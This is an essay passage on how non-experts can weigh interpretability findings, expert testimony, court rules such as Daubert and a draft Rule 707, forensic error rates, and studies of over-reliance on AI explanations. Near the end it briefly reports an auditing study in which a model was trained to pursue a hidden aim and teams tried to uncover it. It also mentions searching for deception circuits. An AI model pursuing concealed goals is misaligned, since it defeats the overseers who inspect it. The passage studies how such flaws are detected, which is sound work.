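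Researchers mostly test interpretations on short, simple prompts, and there are reasons to doubt that the results carry over to other inputs. Makou and colleagues cite work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showing that the circuit for the name task, one of the most studied in the field, can fail systematically on harmless variations of the input. They also cite a finding by Miller and colleagues that a good average score can hide failures on individual inputs. Barez and colleagues add that features found in ordinary text may become unreliable on unfamiliar text, and that nothing alerts the user when this happens.

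Sharp predictions are also harder to make about hard questions. For a sum, the interpretation predicts exactly "96". If the right interpretation predicts correctly 90% of the time and wrong ones would predict the same number 1% of the time, one success multiplies the odds in its favour by 90. For a long argument about the future of an alliance, an inspector may be able to predict only that the conclusion will change. Wrong interpretations might predict that 60% of the time, so even if the right one is still correct 90% of the time, a success multiplies the odds by only 1.5. About eleven independent successes of this kind would provide as much evidence as the one sum.

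A model may also answer a hard question using features that nobody can name. An inspector can still record when such a feature is active and what happens when it is removed. But she can't judge whether the model was right to use it without knowing what it stands for.

Researchers who have tested an interpretation only on easy questions need a reason to think that the mechanism works the same way on hard ones. Galileo faced a similar problem when he observed the moons of Jupiter with a telescope he could check only on nearby objects. Unlike Galileo, the researchers can get some evidence for this by checking whether the same circuit is active on the hard questions and whether disabling it changes those answers too.

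### Interpretations of frontier models

Most of the experiments above used models far smaller than those people now rely on. Barez and colleagues report in their review of the field that training the replacement components for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU hours, and they call doing the same for frontier models intractable. That may be too strong for developers with very large budgets, since Anthropic has already made attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. But each graph covers only one prompt, and testing it properly takes many more runs. Probes need little enough computing to be used on large models, but they give only a coarse picture.

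Patching results are also harder to interpret in many recent models. These models contain many small networks called experts, sometimes 256 or more in a layer, and a router chooses a few of them for each word. If researchers patch an activation in one layer, the routers in later layers may choose different experts. If the answer then changes, it is hard to tell whether the patched information or the new experts caused it.

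Researchers have also begun to train language models as interpreters that take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain English. This is far quicker than tracing circuits, but Barez and colleagues report that these interpreters often reconstruct the prompt from the activations and then guess how a model would probably process it. An interpreter that did this could give a plausible account of the preeclampsia case without having detected anything about how the model chose its answer. One could test for this by giving the same questions to a model that is given only the prompt. If that model does equally well, the interpreter's account is no evidence about the internals.

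Some methods give useful results on large models. The Jacobian lens, for example, estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to write. Gurnee and colleagues found in 2026 that the lens was most informative in Claude Sonnet 4.5 between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Readings from earlier layers were noisy, and those from later layers mostly repeated the model's upcoming output. Other researchers can now find small circuits for individual questions in ordinary language, while earlier methods needed a set of similar prompts.

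Barez and colleagues advise treating even a carefully tested interpretation as only the best explanation so far. Their example is a series of studies of networks that combine operations such as shuffles. One team proposed an algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete, and a third then found both accounts incomplete and offered a broader one. These networks were small enough for researchers to examine every weight.

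They also want researchers to state how much of a model they have examined. A team that finds no sign of deception should write that it found no deception circuit among, say, the connections with the top 10% of importance scores, rather than that none exists. The doctor needs the same kind of statement about her diagnosis. Suppose the team reports that the preeclampsia features contributed to the answer and that it examined the strongest tenth of the connections. She has then learnt something about how the model reached its advice, but a shortcut in the other nine tenths could still have determined it.

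## Can people without the expertise make use of such evidence?

Judges regularly have to assess methods they never learnt to use. Before an American jury hears from a toxicologist or a fingerprint examiner, a judge must decide whether the testimony is reliable enough to admit. The judge usually can't check the expert's conclusion, so the argument is mostly about how the expert reached it.

### Methods and conclusions in court

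For much of the twentieth century, American courts commonly asked whether specialists in a field generally accepted an expert's method. The test came from a 1923 case about an early lie detector. It spares judges from assessing the method themselves, but it can approve an unreliable method if the whole field accepts it, as astrologers generally accept astrology.

The Supreme Court replaced this test for federal courts in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. No published study of human patients had found that the drug could cause birth defects, so the families' experts relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the published data. The Court told judges to consider whether scientists can test an expert's method and have tested it, whether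 it has passed peer review, how often it gives wrong results, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it. Judges were to focus "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate".

Daubert lets judges consider a method's error rate, which is outcome evidence, so it doesn't restrict them to process evidence. They may ask how well the method did on earlier questions, but not whether they agree with its answer in the current case.

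Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, worried that the decision would turn judges into amateur scientists. He wrote that he didn't know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its falsifiability (whether some possible observation could prove it wrong), and suspected that some other judges wouldn't know either. When Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges a few years later, only about 6% clearly understood falsifiability, and only about 4% clearly understood error rates.

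In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court conceded that conclusions and methodology "are not entirely distinct from one another". Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals called PCBs in equipment he repaired. His experts cited experiments in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses. Joiner was an adult with a far smaller exposure, and the mice had a different kind of cancer. The Court allowed judges to exclude an expert's opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great.

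The generality problem arises in court when an expert's method can be described in more than one way. Joiner's experts could be said to have relied on animal experiments, which is a respectable method, or to have inferred what a small exposure does to a man from what a huge dose does to an infant mouse, which is a doubtful one. Both descriptions are accurate, and a judge can't choose between them without looking at the conclusion.

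### Forensic tests with known answers

Examiners who compare fingerprints, cartridge cases, hairs or bite marks decide largely by eye whether two samples have the same source. For decades, courts admitted their testimony based on their training and experience. In 2009 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported that DNA analysis was the only forensic method rigorously shown to consistently link a sample to a particular person or source.

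In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology said such evidence should come from testing forensic examiners as black boxes, since they compare samples in their heads. Researchers should give many examiners pairs of samples whose true sources the researchers know, and count the mistakes. The council held that neither experience nor professional certification could replace these tests.

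The table shows, for three studies the council reviewed, how often examiners declared a match between samples from different sources. It leaves out the pairs they called inconclusive.

| Samples | Study | False matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | FBI, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 605 |
| Fingerprints | Miami-Dade police, 2014 | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 |
| Cartridge cases | Ames Laboratory, 2014 | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 |

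Most of the Miami-Dade errors may have been clerical slips. The council accepted fingerprint comparison as valid, but with a higher error rate than many jurors would expect. It thought firearms comparison needed more than one good study and saw little prospect of making bite-mark comparison valid. In 2002, FBI scientists used DNA to recheck 80 hairs that examiners had matched to a person under a microscope, and found that 9 came from somebody else.

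People can dispute even a simple count of mistakes. In the cartridge study, examiners called another 735 of the different-source pairs inconclusive. The error rate falls from 1.5% to 1% if those count as acceptable answers, but rises to 35% if they count as failures to exclude a gun that hadn't fired the cartridge. Unless inconclusive answers count as errors, an examiner could avoid all errors by calling every hard case inconclusive.

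An error rate also doesn't establish how accurate a particular report is. Five of the 218 examiners in the cartridge study made 20 of the 22 false matches. Each examiner had ten different-source pairs, so those five were wrong on about 40% of them, and the other 213 on about 0.1%. Hardly anyone had an error rate near the average. The difficulty of the samples matters too, and a smeared print from a crime scene may be harder than most prints in a test.

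The council distinguished whether a method is valid from whether an examiner applied it properly in a given case. Answering the second question requires evidence about how the examiner worked. A court can ask for her notes and her own test results, and can ask whether she studied the mark from the crime scene before she saw the suspect's print. A judge without expertise in fingerprints can understand this evidence.

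### A proposed rule for AI evidence

A police officer can run a facial recognition program and tell a jury what it reported without knowing how it works. Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, incorporates Daubert but doesn't clearly apply if no expert testifies. In May 2025 the committee that drafts federal evidence rules voted 8 to 1 to publish a new Rule 707 for comment. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the rule would have applied Rule 702's standards to machine output offered without an expert, except for output from simple instruments such as thermometers and scales.

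The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments on the proposed rule. The American Association for Justice feared that it would cover surveillance footage and location data, which courts admit routinely. Other critics expected the cost of technical experts to favour rich litigants. The Justice Department, which had cast the only vote against publication, sent a 13-page letter opposing the rule. On the other side, litigators warned that judges were already taking AI evidence at face value, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

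Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the draft rule as the committee rewrote it in May 2026. A party offering AI output without an expert witness at trial would have to show that the output will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the output, and other proof would be enough only in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

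A draft commentary says that when nobody can explain a system, the judge should usually find that the party relying on it has failed to show that its method is reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The commentary also tells judges to consider whether those studies covered circumstances similar enough to the case.

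If the forensic cases are a guide, the draft is wrong to prefer explanation to validation. Bite-mark examiners could always explain how they reached their conclusions, but they lacked tests of whether those conclusions were accurate. An expert who knows a system well may explain it just as fluently and say as little about its accuracy, so the draft should ordinarily require validation where it is possible. Where validation isn't possible, the draft would keep most unexplainable output from the jury, which seems right for a criminal trial.

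The rule is not in force and may never be. In June 2026 the committee's parent body took no action on it and left it for further study. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), an article from the law firm Baker Botts, describes expert panels that the committee heard in Boston on October 15, where panelists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. On November 3, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were edging towards shelving the judiciary's AI rules project.

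### Does judging a method take the expertise the novice lacks?

Goldman hoped that novices who can't judge an answer could still judge the person who gives it. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that all five of Goldman's kinds of evidence bear on who is reliable, but argues that using them well in a real dispute takes the expertise the novice lacks.

As Goldman showed, a second expert's agreement adds no evidence if that expert would have followed the first whether or not the first was right. But scientists depend on one another all the time, and should. A biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust and ignores lines of research that her colleagues have abandoned. How much dependence is too much varies between fields, and even within one. So a novice has no good way to assess the claim that climate scientists agree only because of groupthink.

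Track records are similarly hard for non-experts to judge. If new brake pads work, the customer learns that the mechanic can fit them, but not whether the car needed them. To find out whether he recommends them too often, a customer would have to compare many drivers with similar cars and habits. In harder cases, experts dispute what counts as success. Economists and epidemiologists still disagree about how many deaths the COVID lockdowns prevented and caused.

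Epistemic trespassing is philosophers' term for an expert judging questions outside her own field, as when a virologist judges whether a lockdown's benefits outweigh its harms. Such judgments are usually unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who decides which of two experts has the better method is also trespassing, with even less preparation.

Levy argues that people use Goldman's evidence only to extend trust they already have. For example, someone who trusts the major universities trusts the professors they appoint, while someone who trusts a network of dissidents trusts the doctors it recommends, who may have genuine degrees. Both people have checked credentials, but the second started by trusting the wrong institutions, and checking more carefully would not correct that.

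I think Levy takes the argument too far. Levy remarks that when a sign of reliability is easy to read, people have usually read it already and the dispute is over. That is plausible, but it means that long-running disputes include more of the hard cases than we would find among all the occasions when people judge sources. Goldman's driver had an easy case, since he settled his question by opening his eyes. Someone who meets a new AI system may be in an easy case or a hard one.

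Choosing between answers may also take less knowledge than working one out, as Levy allows in a footnote, because the rival experts may agree about which issues are central. Two firearms examiners who disagree about a cartridge case may agree that the first examiner shouldn't have known which gun the police suspected. The judge then only has to find out whether that examiner knew.

A reviewer of Levy's paper suggested that novices could look for long traditions of training and citation, which real experts have and dissenters lack. Levy answers that this test exposes cranks but not sophisticated imitators, who can recruit people with excellent credentials. For example, the campaign against climate science had the support of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

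People without the expertise can make better use of tests with known answers. A juror who doesn't know how to compare cartridge cases can understand that examiners wrongly declared a match in 22 of 1,443 comparisons. She still needs help to decide whether the error rate is really 1%, 1.5% or 35%, so the test reduces the expertise she needs but doesn't eliminate it.

A wrong answer from a language model usually reads just like a right one, which makes AI systems in one way a worse case than Levy supposes. Levy says that anybody can see whether ChatGPT is working, since a breakdown produces obvious nonsense or no output at all, but this describes a crash rather than a typical wrong answer.

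### What explanations and traces do to readers

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a paper from November 2026, argues that developers should stop presenting a model's reasoning to users as an explanation. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the model seem like a thinker. That alone isn't enough to make people defer to it, since most people can think but few would be trusted to calculate a drug dose. But people also tend to regard computers as precise and objective. A reader who sees the model as a thinker with a computer's accuracy may let its judgment replace her own instead of weighing it as evidence. She may also infer from good work on one task that the model is competent at others.

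The paper makes an argument and reports no new experiment. To test its claim, researchers have to measure separately whether an explanation makes people accept more answers and whether it helps them accept the right ones. Suppose that people accept 80% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and that explanations raise these figures to 90% and 60%. People are then worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But if the model is right 95% of the time, their rate of correct decisions rises from 79% to 87.5%, because they reject fewer answers. If the model is right half the time, that rate falls from 70% to 65%.

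An experiment with a very accurate model can make explanations look more useful than they are, because people who accept every answer will usually be right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a design that avoids this. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, so anyone who accepted them all would have scored 50%. Participants lost money for mistakes, and different groups saw different material, such as a full reasoning trace or only a summary of it.

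In an experiment with 308 participants, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) contrasts this with the effect of clickable sources, which encouraged people to rely on correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, and readers can often notice inconsistency without knowing the subject.

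But people can use sources to judge an answer only if they open them. Yifan Ding and colleagues (2025) attached relevant or randomly chosen citations to a chatbot's answers. Citations increased trust even when they were random, and trust was lower among participants who checked them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a study which found that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to a source.

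*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) inserted errors into a model's reasoning traces about moral scenarios and separately varied how confident the traces sounded. People often kept trusting flawed reasoning if they agreed with the answer, and a confident tone made them less likely to notice the errors. Brewer's warning about experts' demeanour seems to apply to machines too.

Older work found the same pattern in fact-checking. In an experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024) with 80 participants, people checked claims faster with explanations from ChatGPT than with a search engine, and with similar accuracy overall. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that their accuracy fell when the explanation was wrong. Asking the model to argue both for and against each claim reduced the problem, but people then did no better than with the search engine. *The Decision to Verify* also cites a study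 in which people with access to AI did worse on medical questions and checked fewer facts. Some people make the opposite mistake and keep rejecting good answers however well the model explains them.

Expertise affects how people use an AI's explanations. Xuhai Xu and colleagues (2026) had 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions with the help of an AI model. Explanations written by a language model made the lay participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced physicians were much less likely to be misled by its mistakes. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The averages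 don't show whether the dermatologists rejected more of the AI's mistakes or just agreed with it more often.

Explanations help most when the reader could have done much of the checking anyway. The physicians, like the engineer with the bridge design, could compare the stated reasons with what they saw on the skin. For the lay participants, as for the councillor, the explanation was mainly a sign of competence, and it came with right and wrong answers alike.

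Even professionals can miss a flaw in a source when they are shown evidence of it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised this to about 76%, or 77% with explanations. Accuracy fell to about 62% when the predictions came from a model deliberately built to use a shortcut, such as diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Adding images that highlighted the irrelevant parts of the X-ray the model had supposedly used raised accuracy to only 64%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

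This is discouraging because the explanation showed the fault it was supposed to reveal. Two thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that AI models could have systematic biases of this kind, so training clinicians better might help. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes a study of paediatric care in which some clinicians saw an explanation contradict known medical facts and concluded that the model must know something they didn't.

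The paper infers that even a perfectly faithful trace might not help people reject wrong answers, and that doctors should rely on clinical studies instead. It cites the philosopher Alex John London, who points out that doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that patients improve. That is good advice where researchers can run a trial, but nobody can run one for a forecast about the year 2200, and hiding the reasoning behind such a forecast would also keep it from the few readers who could find a mistake in it. A more modest policy would be to let specialists see traces without showing them to everybody as a reason to believe the answer.

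### Learning from inspectors

Few users will study an attribution graph or check a long trace line by line. They will hear that someone inspected a model and approved it, so they will have the inspector's testimony rather than the process evidence itself. Levy's description fits these users well, since they can extend their trust in the inspector to the model if they have a reason to trust the inspector.

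People who can't examine a model themselves have to rely on an inspector's report, which helps only if inspectors are easier to check than models. In one respect they are, because inspectors can make predictions that novices can check. For example, an inspector who says that a film-review classifier relies on actors' names can predict which verdicts will change when someone swaps the names, and people who know nothing about neural networks can see whether she is right. Goldman's eclipse example is similar, since novices who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether one happens when an expert said it would. Such predictions give the inspector a track record, which can cover questions on which the model has none.

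Developers can also test inspectors as the President's Council wanted to test forensic examiners, by planting flaws in some models and counting how many the inspectors find. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Four teams are far too few to estimate an error rate, and planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. But many such trials, including some on models with no planted flaw, would supply the pass rates that real inspections lack.

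Openness here includes access to the system. The draft commentary on Rule 707 tells judges to ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated a system, and whether the opposing side and outside evaluators can obtain the system, for instance through research licences. A novice who can't read an inspection report still gains something from its publication if capable critics can read it, have the access to repeat the work and would say so if they found a mistake. If critics had no access, their silence is not evidence that the report is correct.

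Developers also have to disclose failed inspections. The inspector described earlier passes 90% of sound methods and 20% of shortcuts, and a pass raised confidence in an unchecked answer from 75% to 88%. If a developer commissions three independent inspections of that quality, at least one inspector will pass a shortcut 49% of the time and a sound method almost always. If the developer then announces only that an inspector passed the model, users who know of this practice should raise their confidence only to 82%. A public register that lists inspections before they begin would prevent the developer from hiding the failures.

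Replication helps to the extent that the second inspector could have disagreed. If two such inspectors work independently and both pass the model, confidence should rise to 93%, but if the second adopts the first's verdict, it should stay at 88%. In 2004 an FBI examiner matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed, but they knew the first examiner's conclusion. The FBI held Mayfield for two weeks before Spanish police, who had doubted the match from early on, matched the print to another man.

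Inspectors who depend on a developer for money or access have a reason to approve its models, whatever their skill. Levy compares the situation with the growth of anonymous markets. When buyers could no longer know every seller's reputation, governments passed laws and traders set up associations and exchanges to vouch for goods and credit. Levy wants similar institutions for knowledge, so that the signs people rely on are better indicators of reliability. This would help even users who never examine evidence about a model's process, if the institutions are trustworthy and people trust them.

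An inspector who is skilled with models can tell users only part of what they need to know. Even a perfect record at finding planted flaws wouldn't qualify her to say whether the protein ratio a model relies on predicts a disease. Patients would also have to trust medical researchers on that question.
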